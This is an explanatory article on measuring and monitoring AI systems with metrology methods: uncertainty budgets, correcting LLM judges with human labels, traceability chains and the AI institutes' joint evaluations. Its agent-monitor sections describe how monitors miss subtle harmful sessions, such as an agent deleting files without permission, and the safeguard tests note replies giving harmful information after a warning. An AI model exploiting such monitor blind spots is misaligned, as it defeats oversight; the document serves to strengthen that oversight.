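In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) simulated the monitoring of two chest X-ray programs at two British hospital trusts. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform. The platform has no correct diagnoses to check the AI against, so it uses CUSUM charts to detect whether the odds of the AI reporting a given finding have doubled or halved. Each chart has about a 5% chance of a false alarm. The charts adjust for patients' age and sex, but a real change in disease could still look like a change in the AI.

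The study also asked trained readers to accept or reject the AI's output on 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months. Agreement held steady at one trust and rose at the other, although neither vendor updated its program. Luis and colleagues suspect automation bias, a growing tendency to accept whatever the machine reports. The readers may instead have learned to interpret the AI's output correctly. Including some X-rays the AI is known to have misread would help distinguish these explanations, because readers with automation bias would accept more of the errors over time. A team that relies on people to check its AI needs to test those people in a similar way.

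The study lost part of its evidence because the platform kept raw data for only 30 days and the researchers extracted one trust's data after that. They could report results on inputs and AI outputs only for the other trust.

### Agent monitors and gas detectors

There is less experience with monitoring general-purpose AI. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants in total. Participants asked how often to monitor, whether to do so on a schedule or in response to events, and "Does continuous really mean continuous?" They also reported that reliable reference data and agreed baselines were lacking, and that long agent tasks were especially expensive to monitor. The report records these as open questions, and NIST has no recommended recalibration interval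 for AI monitors comparable to the 120 months it recommends for an 18-inch steel rule.

Gas detectors offer a useful model for checking a monitor that reads AI agents' activity records. Technicians test a detector with zero gas, which contains none of the target gas, and with span gas, which contains a known concentration of it. For an agent monitor, the equivalent of zero gas is a set of records that people have confirmed to be harmless. The equivalent of span gas is a set of records known to contain something the monitor should flag, such as an agent deleting files without permission.

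Both sets are necessary, for the same reason that the prime-number test needed composite numbers. A monitor that flags everything would catch every known-bad record. A team also can't judge the monitor from the number of alarms in ordinary use. Suppose agents complete 100,000 sessions a day, of which ten are harmful:

| State of the monitor | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Total alarms |
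|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally: 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| Detection falls to 50% | 5 | 1,000 | 1,005 |
| False alarms rise to 2% | 9 | 2,000 | 2,009 |

The rise in false alarms is obvious, and it could leave reviewers too little time to read each alarm properly. Known-bad records would reveal the loss of detection, which is far more dangerous but changes the total by only four, much less than normal day-to-day variation.

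Workers also give portable gas detectors a quick "bump test", a burst of gas that shows whether the alarm sounds but not whether the reading is accurate. A blatant known-bad record tests a monitor in the same way. Suppose a monitor scores records from 0 to 100 and raises an alarm at 70. If it becomes more lenient, both a blatant record and a subtle one might score 14 points lower. The blatant record would fall from 99 to 85 and still set off the alarm, but the subtle one would fall from 74 to 60 and no longer do so. The check set therefore needs subtle cases as well as blatant ones. The team should also chart the scores, because a drop in the blatant record's score is a warning even when the alarm still sounds.

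Where real cases exist, they are the best source of known-bad records. For AI that checks radiotherapy machines, *Artificial Intelligence in Image Assisted Radiation Oncology* suggests testing it over time with real machine faults and setup errors. Agent developers may have too few real incidents and need to write some examples themselves. Invented misbehaviour may be easier to spot than real misbehaviour, and the check would then overstate the monitor's detection rate.

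### What a small check set can show

If a monitor makes no errors on a check set, its true error rate could still be well above zero. The table gives the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence:

| Records checked, with no errors | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A monitor that catches all 20 known-bad records could still miss one harmful session in seven. The requirement for false alarms is much stricter because there are so many ordinary sessions. A monitor that flags none of 300 harmless records could still have a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would mean 1,000 false alarms a day in the example above. Harmless records are at least easy to collect, because nearly all sessions are harmless.

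Small sets are also poor at detecting change. Suppose a monitor normally catches 95% of known-bad records, and the team investigates whenever it misses four or more out of 20. A monitor still performing at 95% would fail this check only 1.6% of the time, but one that had fallen to 85% would fail it only 35% of the time. With 200 records and a threshold of 18 or more misses, those figures would be about 1% and 99%. These calculations treat the records as independent, so a set of 200 variations on the same deleted file would be much less informative.

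Another way to look for misses is to re-read records that the monitor did not flag. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists re-read a random selection of the X-rays that an AI has classified as normal. If the AI were wrong about one in 100 of them, a sample of 300 would contain about three errors. In the agent example, a healthy monitor misses one harmful session a day among the roughly 99,000 it does not flag. A random sample of 300 of those sessions would have a 0.3% chance of including the missed one.

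Reviewers are more likely to find misses if they choose sessions that scored just below the alarm threshold or involved risky actions, much as Netflix favoured new titles. This finds misses only where the team already expects them, so reading a few random sessions is still worthwhile.

Cost will limit how often a team can run a large set, especially if each record covers hours of an agent's work. As a compromise based on the in-service method, the team could run a few records of blatant misbehavior and a few harmless ones every day to confirm that the monitor works at all. It could then run the full set only after known updates, after failed daily checks and at the end of each calendar interval.

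Calibration gas comes with a certificate stating its composition and the uncertainty of that composition. The certificate often includes an expiry date, because some gases react or leak away in storage. Stored records of agent activity do not decay, but they become less like agents' current work as agents gain new tools and take on new tasks. Before a team replaces its records, it should run the same version of the monitor on both the old and new sets, so that later results can be compared with earlier ones.

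## Uncertainty budgets for AI evaluation scores

A small check set is only one reason a score may be wrong. The judge may be biased, the test may happen to contain easy tasks, or the computer running the test may be short of memory. Metrologists list all these sources of error in an uncertainty budget and combine them into a single figure.

### The method of the GUM

The standard method comes from JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), better known as the GUM from its subtitle, *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement*. NIST's *Standard Operating Procedure for the Assignment of Uncertainty* (2019) turns it into eight steps for calibration laboratories. The first two are to define the measurand and to list everything that could affect the result. When an LLM labels text, for example, Camuffo and colleagues would look for variation in how the labelled concept is defined,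 how the prompt is worded and laid out, which answers the model prefers, how software extracts the label from the reply, and how several labels are combined into one.

The laboratory then gives each source a standard uncertainty, expressed as a standard deviation. A Type A evaluation calculates this statistically, for example from the scatter of repeated measurements. A Type B evaluation uses other knowledge, such as a calibration certificate or a manufacturer's specification. If an error is known only to lie within ±a, *Guidelines for Evaluating and Expressing the Uncertainty of NIST Measurement Results* (Taylor and Kuyatt, 1994) treats every value in that range as equally likely, which gives a standard uncertainty of a/√3. A thermometer accurate to within 0.5 °C therefore has a standard uncertainty of 0.29 °C. Taylor and Kuyatt add that a Type A figure based on little data isn't necessarily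 more reliable than a well-founded Type B one.

Each source also has a sensitivity, which is how far the result moves when that source changes by one unit. The one-metre steel rod grows by about 0.012 mm per degree, so an uncertainty of 0.29 °C in its temperature adds about 0.003 mm to the uncertainty of its length. The GUM combines the sources like this:

u² = Σ (cᵢuᵢ)² + 2 Σ rᵢⱼ(cᵢuᵢ)(cⱼuⱼ)

Here u is the combined standard uncertainty, uᵢ is the standard uncertainty of source i and cᵢ is its sensitivity. The second sum covers every pair of sources, and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, r is 0 and only the squares remain, so uncertainties of 3 and 4 combine to 5. If the errors always move together, r is 1 and the total is 7. If they always move in opposite directions, r is −1 and the total is 1.

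NIST gives the example of a technician who fills a 100-gallon tank by emptying a 25-gallon vessel into it four times. Any error in the vessel's volume recurs with each fill, so the uncertainty of the total is four times that of the vessel. With four vessels whose errors were independent, it would be only twice that of a single vessel. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) warns against ignoring such dependencies or leaving out any source of uncertainty that contributes meaningfully.

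The last step is to multiply u by a coverage factor, usually 2. If the errors roughly follow a normal distribution, the resulting range has about a 95% chance of containing the true value. The factor needs to be larger when u is estimated from few measurements. For example, Taylor and Kuyatt use 2.26 for ten measurements.

The GUM assumes that the laboratory has corrected every significant bias it knows about. The budget includes the uncertainty of each correction, not the bias itself. NIST lets a laboratory leave a bias uncorrected and allow for it in the stated uncertainty, but only if the bias is smaller than the combined uncertainty and the certificate explains what the laboratory did.

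### A budget for a 60% score

Suppose a company tests a coding agent on 500 tasks, and an LLM judge passes 63% of its solutions. People check the judge's verdicts on 200 of the agent's solutions to other, similar tasks. The judge passed 12 solutions that people failed, and failed 6 that people passed. It passed a net 6 too many out of 200, or 3 percentage points, so the corrected score is 60%.

| Source | Type | Estimate | Standard uncertainty (points) |
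|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | A | √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) | 2.2 |
| Correction of judge bias | A | Scatter of the differences between human and judge, divided by √200 | 2.1 |
| Test infrastructure | B | Up to 2.6 points either way, divided by √3 | 1.5 |
| Repeated runs | A | Extra scatter between runs on different days | 0.8 |
| Combined | | √(2.2² + 2.1² + 1.5² + 0.8²) | 3.5 |
| Expanded | | 2 × 3.5 | 7 |

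The numbers are illustrative. Every row is in points of the final score, so the sensitivities are all 1. The calculation treats the errors as independent. The last source covers only effects that shift a whole run, such as a busy server, because the 2.2 points already include random variation in the agent's results on individual tasks.

The company should report 60% ± 7 points. Doubling both the tasks and the human labels would reduce the combined uncertainty from 3.5 points to 2.7. Using ten times as many tasks would reduce it slightly less, to 2.8, because the choice-of-tasks row would fall to 0.7 points but the other rows would stay the same.

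The budget also shows how much the judge reduces the uncertainty. The first two rows together come to 3.0 points. If the company had dropped the judge and averaged the 200 human verdicts, the uncertainty from those rows would have been 3.5 points, so using the judge on 500 more solutions reduced it by half a point.

### Which tasks the score is about

Researchers have had formulas for the first row for some time. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) recounts that Miller made the statistical case for error bars on benchmark results in 2024 and supplied the methods for task sampling, but did not cover tests scored by an LLM judge. The practice has spread slowly. In Anand's audit of 628 papers, fewer than one in four stated whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once.

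Whether the choice of tasks belongs in the budget depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the agency's 2026 publication AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). If the company only wants to report how the agent does on these 500 tasks, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, and the only uncertainty left is the random variation between the agent's attempts. The full 2.2 points apply if the company makes a claim about coding tasks of this kind in general. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy while the evidence for a difference in generalized accuracy is weak.

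NIST's researchers tested 22 models on three benchmarks and separated the variation between questions from the variation between attempts at the same question. A set of models averaged roughly 83% both on questions about reading simple tables and on questions about whether arguments were logically valid. Their results on the table questions were more consistent across attempts at the same question but varied more between questions. Adding questions would therefore be the best way to reduce the uncertainty in the table score, while repeating the same questions would do more for the logic score.

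NIST calculated these figures with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. These mixed models often give narrower intervals than a simple average, but they require more assumptions about the data.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

The second row of the budget uses a simple form of prediction-powered inference. The judge scores everything, people label a random sample, and the average difference between their labels and the judge's scores on that sample is used to correct the judge's overall average. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) extends the idea to nine common statistical tests and provides it in a free software package, evalstats.

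Without the correction, LLM judges' scores can show a difference that human raters' scores do not. Arawjo averaged the scores that six LLM judges gave to 860 essays, written by students learning English on four topics. Trained raters had already marked all the essays, and their scores showed no significant difference between topics (p = 0.47). On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the judges' agreement with the raters was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which researchers conventionally call "substantial". But a standard test on the judges' raw scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019). On a five-point scale, the judges had marked essays on being busy 0.15 points too high and essays on distance learning 0.06 points too low. After correction with the raters' scores for the 120 sampled essays, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

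Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random samples of essays. The corrected test reported a difference in 5.0% of them, the rate expected from chance alone. The uncorrected test would have misled the researcher every time, because its result doesn't depend on which essays people label.

High agreement between judge and raters does not prevent false findings either. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because when a judge has little random error, even a small bias becomes statistically significant but hardly lowers the agreement score.

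The number of human labels that a judge effectively adds depends on how well its scores correlate with people's:

n_eff = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of human labels, N is the number of items the judge scored and ρ is the correlation. In the essay example ρ² was 0.42, so 30 human labels and about 215 judge scores per topic gave roughly the same precision as 47 human labels alone. Arawjo recommends at least 30 randomly chosen human labels for each condition, none used to tune the judge. He advises against using a judge if ρ² is below 0.2.

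The correction can easily become the largest item in an uncertainty budget. Landesberg and Narayan had a judge score answers to 4,961 prompts and used reference labels from GPT-5 for 5% of them to correct the scores. Uncertainty in the correction made up about 90% of the total variance, so adding more judge scores would barely have reduced it. Ordinary 95% intervals around the raw judge scores never contained the reference value in 50 repetitions, while intervals that included the correction and its uncertainty contained it about 95% of the time.

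### What repeated runs of one judge miss

A team without human labels might estimate the judge's uncertainty by running it several times, but this can miss most of that uncertainty. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that scores varied two to four times as much between three different judges rating the same outputs as between ten runs of one judge. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that agreement between runs supports conclusions only about the prompt and model used.

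The choice of judge can add much more uncertainty to a score than the choice of questions. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark marked from 1 to 10, and then judge one another's answers. The paper's variance figures for GPT-5.2 imply that, with one answer per question and one judge, the choice of questions contributes a standard uncertainty of 0.09 points and the choice of judge 0.58. Some judges also favoured particular models. Qwen 2.5, which the five judges together rated lowest, gave its own answers 8.02, tied for the highest score it gave any model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave Qwen 2.5 its lowest score, 5.99.

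Their remedy is to rotate the judges, so that each one scores an equal share of the answers and the differences in severity cancel. With five judge calls per question, a single randomly chosen judge disagreed with the average of all five judges about which model was best in 51% of trials. Rotation reduced this to 20%. If all five judges share a bias, rotation does not remove it, and the team would need human labels to find it.

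Even the scatter in a single judge's scores is easy to mismeasure. When Anand sent repeat requests through an online gateway, 99.8% at first came back as exact copies from the gateway's cache, so the judge appeared to have no noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), by contrast, differences between repeated scores of the same question accounted for 44.7% of the variance in single scores. Averaging over many questions reduces this noise, but not a judge's consistent severity.

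### Memory limits and agent scores

Tests of AI agents have a source of uncertainty that question-and-answer tests largely avoid. The agent installs software and runs programs on a computer the tester provides, and that computer can run out of memory. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model under six resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The strictest setting shut down a task the moment it exceeded its recommended allocation, and the most generous set no limit.

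The success rate was 6 points higher without resource limits than under the strictest setting. Raising the limit to three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes. The share of tasks that failed for infrastructure reasons fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score changed no more than it could have by chance, because the agent would have failed most of those tasks anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6 points, so the extra resources were helping the agent solve tasks.

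The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, providing five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic's staff have also noticed scores varying with the time of day but have not measured this.

These results can fill in the third row of the budget by Type B evaluation. If a reader doesn't know which resource setting a tester used, and treats every value in the 6-point range on Terminal-Bench as equally likely, the standard uncertainty is 3/√3, or 1.7 points. If the tester kept to the moderate settings, where scores varied by just under 2 points, the standard uncertainty is about 0.6 points. If the tester publishes the setting and makes it part of the measurand, this source of uncertainty mostly disappears. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points until the testers have documented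 and matched their configurations.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since adopted the company's method. For version 4.0, they ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose limits that did not affect the scores, including a flat eight-hour limit per task.

### Why a change can be easier to measure than a score

Suppose the company releases a new version of its agent a month later and runs the same 500 tasks with the same judge and the same computers. The score rises by 5 points, because the new version passes 40 tasks that the old one failed and fails 15 that the old one passed. The budget for this change looks quite different from the budget for either score:

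| Source | One score (points) | Change between two scores (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Correction of judge bias | 2.1 | 0 |
| Instability of the judge | – | 1.0 |
| Test infrastructure | 1.5 | 0 |
| Repeated runs | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Combined | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Expanded | 7 | 4.2 |

In a subtraction, one score has a sensitivity of 1 and the other of −1, so errors that the two scores share cancel in the GUM's formula. If the judge is 3 points too lenient both times, the difference is unaffected and needs no correction. The same applies to a memory limit that makes both versions fail the same number of tasks. Testing both versions on the same tasks also greatly reduces the uncertainty in the first row, because the 445 tasks with unchanged results add no scatter. With a new set of tasks, this row would have been 3.1 points.

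The differences between runs do not cancel, because each run has its own error, and two independent errors of 0.8 combine to 1.1. The budget for the change also needs a separate row for the judge's instability. In the budget for a single score, the human labels covered this, because people checked the judge in the same month. For the change, the company needs evidence that the judge stayed the same. Its anchor set shows no shift, with a standard uncertainty of 1 point.

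The 5-point rise exceeds the difference's expanded uncertainty of 4.2 points, so the company has reasonable evidence of an improvement even though it knows each score only to within 7 points. If it had treated the two scores as unrelated, the expanded uncertainty of the difference would have been about 10 points, more than the rise itself. Generalizability theory, a branch of educational statistics, makes the same distinction by separating relative error from absolute error. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* describes relative error as including only what changes the order of the items, while absolute error also includes whatever moves all scores up or down together.

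The cancellation works only if the conditions stay the same. Terminal-Bench now uses its version numbers to show when they have changed. A new first number means testers must rerun the agents, for example because the tasks or memory limits have changed. A new second number means they only need to regrade the old runs, and a new third number means the old results still stand.

### When the judge's bias does not cancel

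An unchanged judge can still be biased differently towards two versions of a system, as Jiapeng Li found with coding agents. In the example, the judge accepted 12 of 80 bad solutions and rejected 6 of 120 good ones. If those error rates hold, a true gain of 5 points will appear as 4, because the better version produces fewer bad solutions for the judge to accept by mistake.

A change of style can cause more serious errors. Arawjo simulated a writing assistant whose developer adds instructions to write more plainly. The true improvement was 1.5 points out of 25, but the new replies were shorter and the judge favoured long ones. The judge's raw scores showed a difference of −0.08 points, so the developer would have concluded that the instructions had no effect. With human labels for 15 pairs of replies, the corrected estimate was a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

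Statisticians call this kind of favouritism an interaction between system and judge, and adding tasks does not reduce it. Anand measured it by having nine judges score 42 AI systems, three times each, on questions from four sets. Each system was one of 14 models with one of three prompts. With a single judge, the error variance in comparing systems is

σ²(system × judge) + terms that shrink as the number of questions grows

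Even with unlimited questions, the smallest difference one judge could reliably detect was between 0.40 and 1.09 points on a 0-to-5 scale. The median of 60 improvements that Anand collected from published papers was 0.28 points.

These limits depend on which judges are included. Three of the nine, including a deliberately weak one, were included to test the method, and a single judge was considerably more reliable when they were left out. The systems also came from 14 different models, and a judge may well treat two versions of one product more alike than it treats two different models.

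Asking the judge to choose between two answers, instead of scoring each separately, almost eliminated the interaction in Anand's data. But it introduced an order bias, and a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. A team can cancel this bias by showing the judge every pair in both orders.

### Precision and the intended quantity

Each row of a budget describes how far a score may be from the value of the measurand, and the method takes the measurand as given. Arawjo explicitly leaves it to other work to establish whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A benchmark of coding puzzles could have an expanded uncertainty of 1 point and still be a poor guide to how well an agent would maintain a company's software.

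In one task in Anthropic's experiment, the agent has to fit a statistical model to data. Some agents begin by installing a large set of standard software. This works when there is plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the computer runs out before the agent has written any of its solution. Other agents write the mathematics from scratch and succeed either way. Two laboratories could test the same agents under different limits, each with a careful uncertainty budget and many repeated runs, and rank them in opposite orders without either making an error. One would have measured how well the agents work with scarce resources, and the other how well they use plentiful ones. If the laboratories had said only that they were measuring "coding ability", the disagreement would come from definitional uncertainty, which neither budget included.

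## Traceability chains and comparisons between laboratories

An uncertainty budget describes how far a score may be from a laboratory's own reference. Two laboratories can compare their scores only if their references agree, and metrologists establish this by tracing both references back to a common standard. They then test these traceability chains by having several laboratories measure the same object.

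### A chain for an agent monitor

Suppose a company uses a cheap monitor to read every session of its AI agents and count the sessions that broke the company's rules. The company could check the monitor against a strong LLM judge, the judge against labels from a panel of people, and the panel against written guidelines that define a violation. Each check in this chain needs its own record, much like a calibration certificate.

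| Link | What to record | Uncertainty to state | How the link can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor to judge | The sessions both scored, the date, and the snapshot and prompt of each model | Scatter of the differences between monitor and judge | A provider updates either model after the comparison |
| Judge to panel | The labelled sessions, how the company sampled them, and the judge's snapshot and prompt | Scatter of the differences between judge and panel | A model wrote some of the "human" labels |
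| Panel to guidelines | The version of the guidelines, the raters' training and each rater's labels | Differences between panels trained separately on the same text | Someone rewrites the guidelines and keeps the old labels |

Suppose the monitor flags 8% of sessions. In a random sample of 10,000 sessions, it flagged 300 that the judge passed, and the judge flagged 100 that it passed, so by the judge's standard the monitor flags 2 percentage points too many. The panel labelled 300 sessions chosen at random from that sample. The judge missed 6 violations that the panel found and flagged 3 sessions that the panel passed, so by the panel's standard the judge flags 1 percentage point too few. The corrected rate is 8 − 2 + 1 = 7%.

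The standard uncertainties of the two corrections are about 0.2 and 1.0 points. If differences between panels add another 0.8, the combined standard uncertainty is √(0.2² + 1.0² + 0.8²) = 1.3 points, and the company should report 7% ± 2.6 points. If it had ended the chain at the judge, it would have reported 6% ± 0.4 points, a range that excludes 7%. Comparing the monitor with the judge on more sessions would narrow that range without moving it closer to the panel's answer.

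Many teams end the traceability chain at the judge. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing systems either treat the judge's output as the truth or apply rough corrections, such as combining several prompts, without modelling the judge's errors.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a set of 54 code-quality test cases, 15 of which human experts had scored. A model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39, so for most of the cases "agreement with the reference" meant agreement with another model, a weakness the paper acknowledges. A model can serve as a link in a traceability chain if its uncertainty is carried forward, but 15 cases are too few to establish that uncertainty well. Even a model that matched the experts on 15 new cases could plausibly be wrong on up to 18% of others.

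*LLJ Cards* (2026) proposes a standard document for describing LLM judges. Users would record the evidence that a judge is valid, such as its correlation with human judgements, along with the limits of that evidence and the likely consequences of a misleading evaluation. To work as a calibration certificate, the card would also have to include the judge's snapshot, the date and the uncertainty.

### Judges that only other models have checked

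Some teams use a second model to check the judge, and a third to check the second. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, warn that such a stack can become internally consistent while moving away from human judgement or the facts of the task. They call this "meta-evaluation drift" and present it as a risk, without estimating how often it happens. If every model prefers fluent answers to accurate ones, for example, more layers may strengthen that preference. Despite the word "drift", the gap can grow as a team adds layers, without any single model changing.

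They advise treating agreement among model judges as insufficient and comparing the judges with people or with the outcome of the task. The outside anchor can be something other than human judgment, such as the software's own tests for a coding agent.

A judge is especially likely to mislead when the systems it grades are better than it is. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that in an extreme case the judge will rank them in exactly the wrong order. For example, suppose a judge answers 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model X gets the same 84 right and 4 more, and model Y gets the same 84 right and 8 more. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, X scores 96 and Y only 92, because the judge marks their extra correct answers as wrong. Real models don't fit this pattern exactly. When Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on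 a multiple-choice benchmark, supplied the key for ten leading models, their order changed a great deal but did not fully reverse.

A judge can agree with human labels on most answers and still rank two models in the wrong order. If it agrees with the labels on a share r of each model's answers, its average score for a model can be wrong by up to 1 − r in either direction. The judge is certain to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 20 percentage points at 90% agreement.

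Human labels can correct such a bias, but needing them limits how much labelling the judge can save. Under the formula in the previous section, n human labels combined with unlimited judge scores are worth n / (1 − ρ²) human labels, where ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of score. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it is grading, so such a judge can at most double the value of the human labels.

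The reason is that a good model rarely fails. If the tested model is right 90% of the time and the judge misgrades 10% of its answers, the judge makes as many errors as the model. In the most favourable case, where the judge's only errors are good answers marked as bad, ρ² is 0.44 and 200 human labels combined with the judge's grades give an estimate as precise as 360 human labels alone. If half of the judge's errors are bad answers marked as good, the equivalent is only about 250. In experiments on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found that the judge reduced the number of human labels needed by more than half only when leading models graded much weaker ones.

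The limit does not apply to a judge that grades more accurately than the tested model performs, for example because it has a reliable answer key. There may be no such judge for the newest models on open-ended tasks. In that case, the link to human labels is the hardest one to replace.

### How laboratories test their chains

Paperwork can show that a traceability chain is complete, but not that everyone along it did the work correctly. To check the work, metrologists circulate a stable object, called a travelling standard, among several laboratories, and each reports a measured value with an uncertainty. A pilot laboratory usually measures the object before and after its journey to check that it has not changed. Since 1999, national metrology institutes have used such published comparisons as grounds for accepting one another's calibration certificates.

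A common way to judge two results is the normalised error:

Eₙ = (x₁ − x₂) / √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results and U₁ and U₂ are their expanded uncertainties. If Eₙ is between −1 and 1, the results agree within the uncertainties the laboratories stated.

Suppose two laboratories test the same coding agent on the same 500 tasks with the same judge. One reports 60% and the other 52%, each with an expanded uncertainty of 7 points. Eₙ is 8 / 9.9, or 0.8, which is below the usual limit of 1 but may understate the disagreement. The formula treats the two laboratories' errors as independent, but errors from the shared tasks and judge largely cancel in the difference between the results.

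To calculate the uncertainty of the difference, suppose that 50 tasks passed only at the first laboratory and 10 only at the second, which gives a scatter of 1.5 points. Using the earlier budget's figures for test infrastructure (1.5) and repeated runs (0.8) at each laboratory, the expanded uncertainty of the difference is

2 × √(1.5² + 2 × 1.5² + 2 × 0.8²) ≈ 5.7 points

The ratio is now 1.4, so the laboratories' results differ by more than their uncertainty budgets account for. At least one laboratory has probably overlooked or underestimated a source of uncertainty, such as a memory limit.

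AI laboratories can circulate exact copies of a model's parameters, which, unlike a physical standard, do not wear out or get scratched on the way. They can also circulate stored outputs. If two laboratories get different scores for the same model but score the same stored outputs alike, the difference comes from how they ran the model. If they also score the stored outputs differently, they need to compare their judges, annotators and guidelines.

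### The joint tests of the AI institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Until recently it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In January 2026, participating members published papers on two joint exercises, the second of which had two parts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether models' safeguards work in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of AI agents.

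| | Safeguards by language | Agents: data leaks and fraud | Agents: cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models | Two other unnamed models |
| Material | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts, ten languages | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | 119 tasks from two benchmarks |
| Who ran the models | Singapore; Japan and Australia also ran one language each | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations | UK, EU and Australia |
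| Disagreement between judge and people | Up to 18.9% | 15–36% for one judge, 23–41% for the other | – |

In the language test, Singapore ran the models and sent the replies to other institutes, which annotated them in the languages they knew. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that Singapore built the tools, while Kenya annotated the Kiswahili replies with no recorded direct access to the models. This is like one laboratory weighing an object while others read photographs of the display, which tests the reading but can't reveal an error in the weighing.

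Japan and Australia came closer to a true interlaboratory comparison when they ran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts themselves. They used the same test settings on slightly different systems to find out how much the system mattered. But the exercise's main metrics were the rates of acceptable replies and refusals and the disagreement between judge and annotators, none of which measured how far apart the laboratories' results were.

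The judge and the annotators disagreed most in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). In the most common type of disagreement, a reply began with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted it because of the warning.

Japan's detailed results come very close to the worst case that Dorner and colleagues describe. Annotators found 81 of one model's 400 replies unacceptable, and 30 of the other's. The judge caught only 41 of the 81 and 11 of the 30, and it never rejected a reply that the annotators accepted. It agreed with the annotators on 90% and 95% of the replies, but because all its errors were in the same direction, it overstated the two models' acceptance rates by 10 and 5 points. It also reduced the gap between those rates from about 13 points to 7.5. The agreement rates may be too high, because the annotators could see the judge's verdicts while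 they worked.

The top link of the chain also caused problems. When a reply accidentally repeated a password from the prompt, the annotators of the Chinese replies counted the attack as successful, but those of the English replies did not. Canada's team found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test respect for copyright in Canada, where the poem's copyright had expired in 2016. South Korea reported that the same reviewer sometimes reached a different verdict on a second reading. Still, Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote.

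In the test of data leaks and fraud, Singapore kept the judges' verdicts out of the main annotation sheet, and disagreement was higher. The tasks, models and some of the languages had also changed, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from hiding the verdicts. Some disputes were about the task itself. For example, the judges treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In other disputes, an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. Human annotators failed the agent for partial compliance, while some judges passed it because it had not finished. A guideline defining exactly when a task counts as begun would remove some of this uncertainty.

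Australia, Japan and South Korea also checked Singapore's annotations of the English results. In a larger version of this check, every institute would label the same few hundred English transcripts without seeing the others' labels. This would help separate differences between annotators from differences between languages.

The cybersecurity test had the most suitable design for comparing laboratories. The UK, the EU and Australia ran baseline tests on two benchmarks with the same main settings, including ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each then varied a different set of conditions, such as the prompt or the tools available to the agent. Without the common baseline, a drop in scores after one laboratory removed a tool could be due to other differences in how that laboratory ran the test.

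Seah and colleagues found no significant effect from changing the prompt or removing a single tool. Raising the temperature lowered one model's success rate but not the other's, possibly because the second model had other settings that limited random choices. The same temperature therefore did not create the same conditions for both. Their preferred statistical model included terms for the benchmark, task, AI model, token limit, tools, prompt and temperature, but not for the laboratory. Adding that term would directly estimate how much the three laboratories differed.

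### What the Network now asks of evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that by February 2026 the Network's members had agreed that evaluations should in principle be repeatable and that uncertainty estimates are critical. In July they completed a fuller document for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

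The document distinguishes between producing outputs and scoring them. Evaluators may give different models different prompts if the aim is to see the best each can do, but they should score all the outputs with the same criteria, rubrics and graders, so that a difference in scores reflects the outputs. If they use an LLM judge, they should validate it against human judgements on a representative sample. They should also number each version of the evaluation, keep logs of both the tested model and the judge, and record the model version, the provider and the exact code. These records would provide much of the documentation needed for a traceability chain.

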